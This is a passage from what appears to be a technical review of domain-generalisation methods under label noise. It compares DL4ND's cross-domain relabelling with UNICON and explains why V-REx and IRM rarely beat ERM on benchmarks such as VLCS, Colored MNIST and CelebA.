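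Methods that use high loss to find wrong labels can make large errors because of differences between domains. One of them, UNICON, divides the training images into clean and noisy sets. On VLCS, most of the images it selected as clean came from LabelMe, the collection with the largest share of noisy images, and it treated most of SUN09 as noise. Adding UNICON to SAGM+SWAD lowered accuracy in unseen domains from 87.7% to 82.8%. Making it relabel the same share of images in each domain raised accuracy only to 86.8%. An equal share also doesn't suit collections whose noise ranges from almost none to 60%.

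Wang and colleagues' own method, DL4ND, uses the features as well as the loss. After brief ordinary training, it treats low-loss examples as clean and averages their features for each class in each domain. It then compares every high-loss example with the class averages from *other* domains and gives it the label of the closest average. A difficult photo of a dog can keep its label if it resembles dogs in other domains, even if its background resembles photos of another animal in its own domain.

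The first test of DL4ND used digits rotated by four angles, with 30% of the labels flipped between easily confused pairs. The share of correct labels rose from about 76% to 98%, and accuracy at unseen angles from 87.9% to 97.8%. On VLCS, adding DL4ND raised accuracy in unseen domains from 84.4% to 87.0% for V-REx and from 87.7% to 88.6% for SAGM+SWAD.

CHAMMI-CP, a set of cell images, is noisier, but its domains, which are repetitions of an experiment in one laboratory, are more similar. V-REx was more accurate than ERM in unseen domains (44.8% compared with 42.5%) but less accurate in the training domains (74.8% compared with 77.1%). DL4ND raised V-REx's accuracy in unseen domains to 46.7%.

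Relabelling can also introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues added 40% noise to TerraIncognita, 74.3% of the labels DL4ND changed were correct afterwards, against 64.3% when it compared examples only within their own domain. With 20% noise, adding DL4ND to ERM++ reduced accuracy in unseen domains from 45.0% to 43.2%. Comparing features across domains provides evidence that the loss alone does not, but only if the model has already learned features that identify the same class in different domains.

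### Why benchmark differences are small

V-REx may score about the same as ERM because researchers choose a weak penalty. Krueger and colleagues chose a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ on VLCS and PACS, whereas they searched values from 100 to 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST. With three training domains and $\beta = 0.1$, a domain whose risk is one unit above the average gets a weight of only 1.07 instead of 1. A penalty this weak can't remove a spurious feature, and it can't do much harm when noise differs across domains.

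The usual way of choosing settings also favours spurious features. In a separate test on DomainBed, Krueger and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. On Colored MNIST, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52%, although V-REx had done far better than ERM in the original experiment. In the original training domains, colour predicts 85% of the held-out labels and shape only 75%, so this method selects a model that uses colour, which scores 10% in the original test domain. When either of the other two domains is the test, colour predicts the labels poorly across the training domains, so the selected model uses shape and scores 75%. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to what all three methods achieved.

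Qiao and Low instead chose models using some data from the test domain and still found no clear advantage for V-REx or IRM on real images, so the selection rule can't be the only explanation. But they tried only 20 combinations of settings for each method, and their group DRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA were well below those of earlier researchers.

Spurious features may be less of a problem in real images than in Colored MNIST. Colour is much easier to learn than a digit's shape, but gender in CelebA may be harder to learn than hair colour. Models that start from pretrained features also need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise noisy labels.

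The training domains may also be too similar. Colour's reliability differs by 10 percentage points between the two training domains in Colored MNIST, but the corresponding difference is less than 2 points in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. The variance penalty depends on the square of this difference, so in the simplified model from the second section, $\beta$ would have to be 25 times as large for a 2-point difference to have the same effect.

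The variance of risks across domains is hard to estimate from only a few domains. If domain risks follow a normal distribution, three training domains give a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation from about half to six times the estimate. With iWildCam's 243 training cameras, the interval is within about 10% of the estimate. But having more domains doesn't identify the cause of the variation. IRM and group DRO still did worse than ERM on iWildCam.

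Some failures don't affect the training risks, so neither equalising risks nor subtracting noise would reveal them. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) distinguishes three such failures from underfitting of the training data. In a new domain, the model's features may not separate the classes, they may separate them differently than in training, or the final classifier may fail even though another classifier using the same features would work. The study found that many methods learn features that are invariant across the training domains but not in unseen ones.

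Unmeasured noise could also hide differences between methods, but there is little evidence of this on VLCS. The noise in VLCS is very unequal across domains, yet in Wang and colleagues' comparison V-REx scored only 0.2 points below ERM in unseen domains. A weak penalty would explain why unequal noise did so little harm. A direct test would change the noise in one domain while keeping the domain's images and size and the strength of the penalty fixed. Qiao and Low changed the noise in every domain, and Yu and colleagues changed the amount of data along with the noise.
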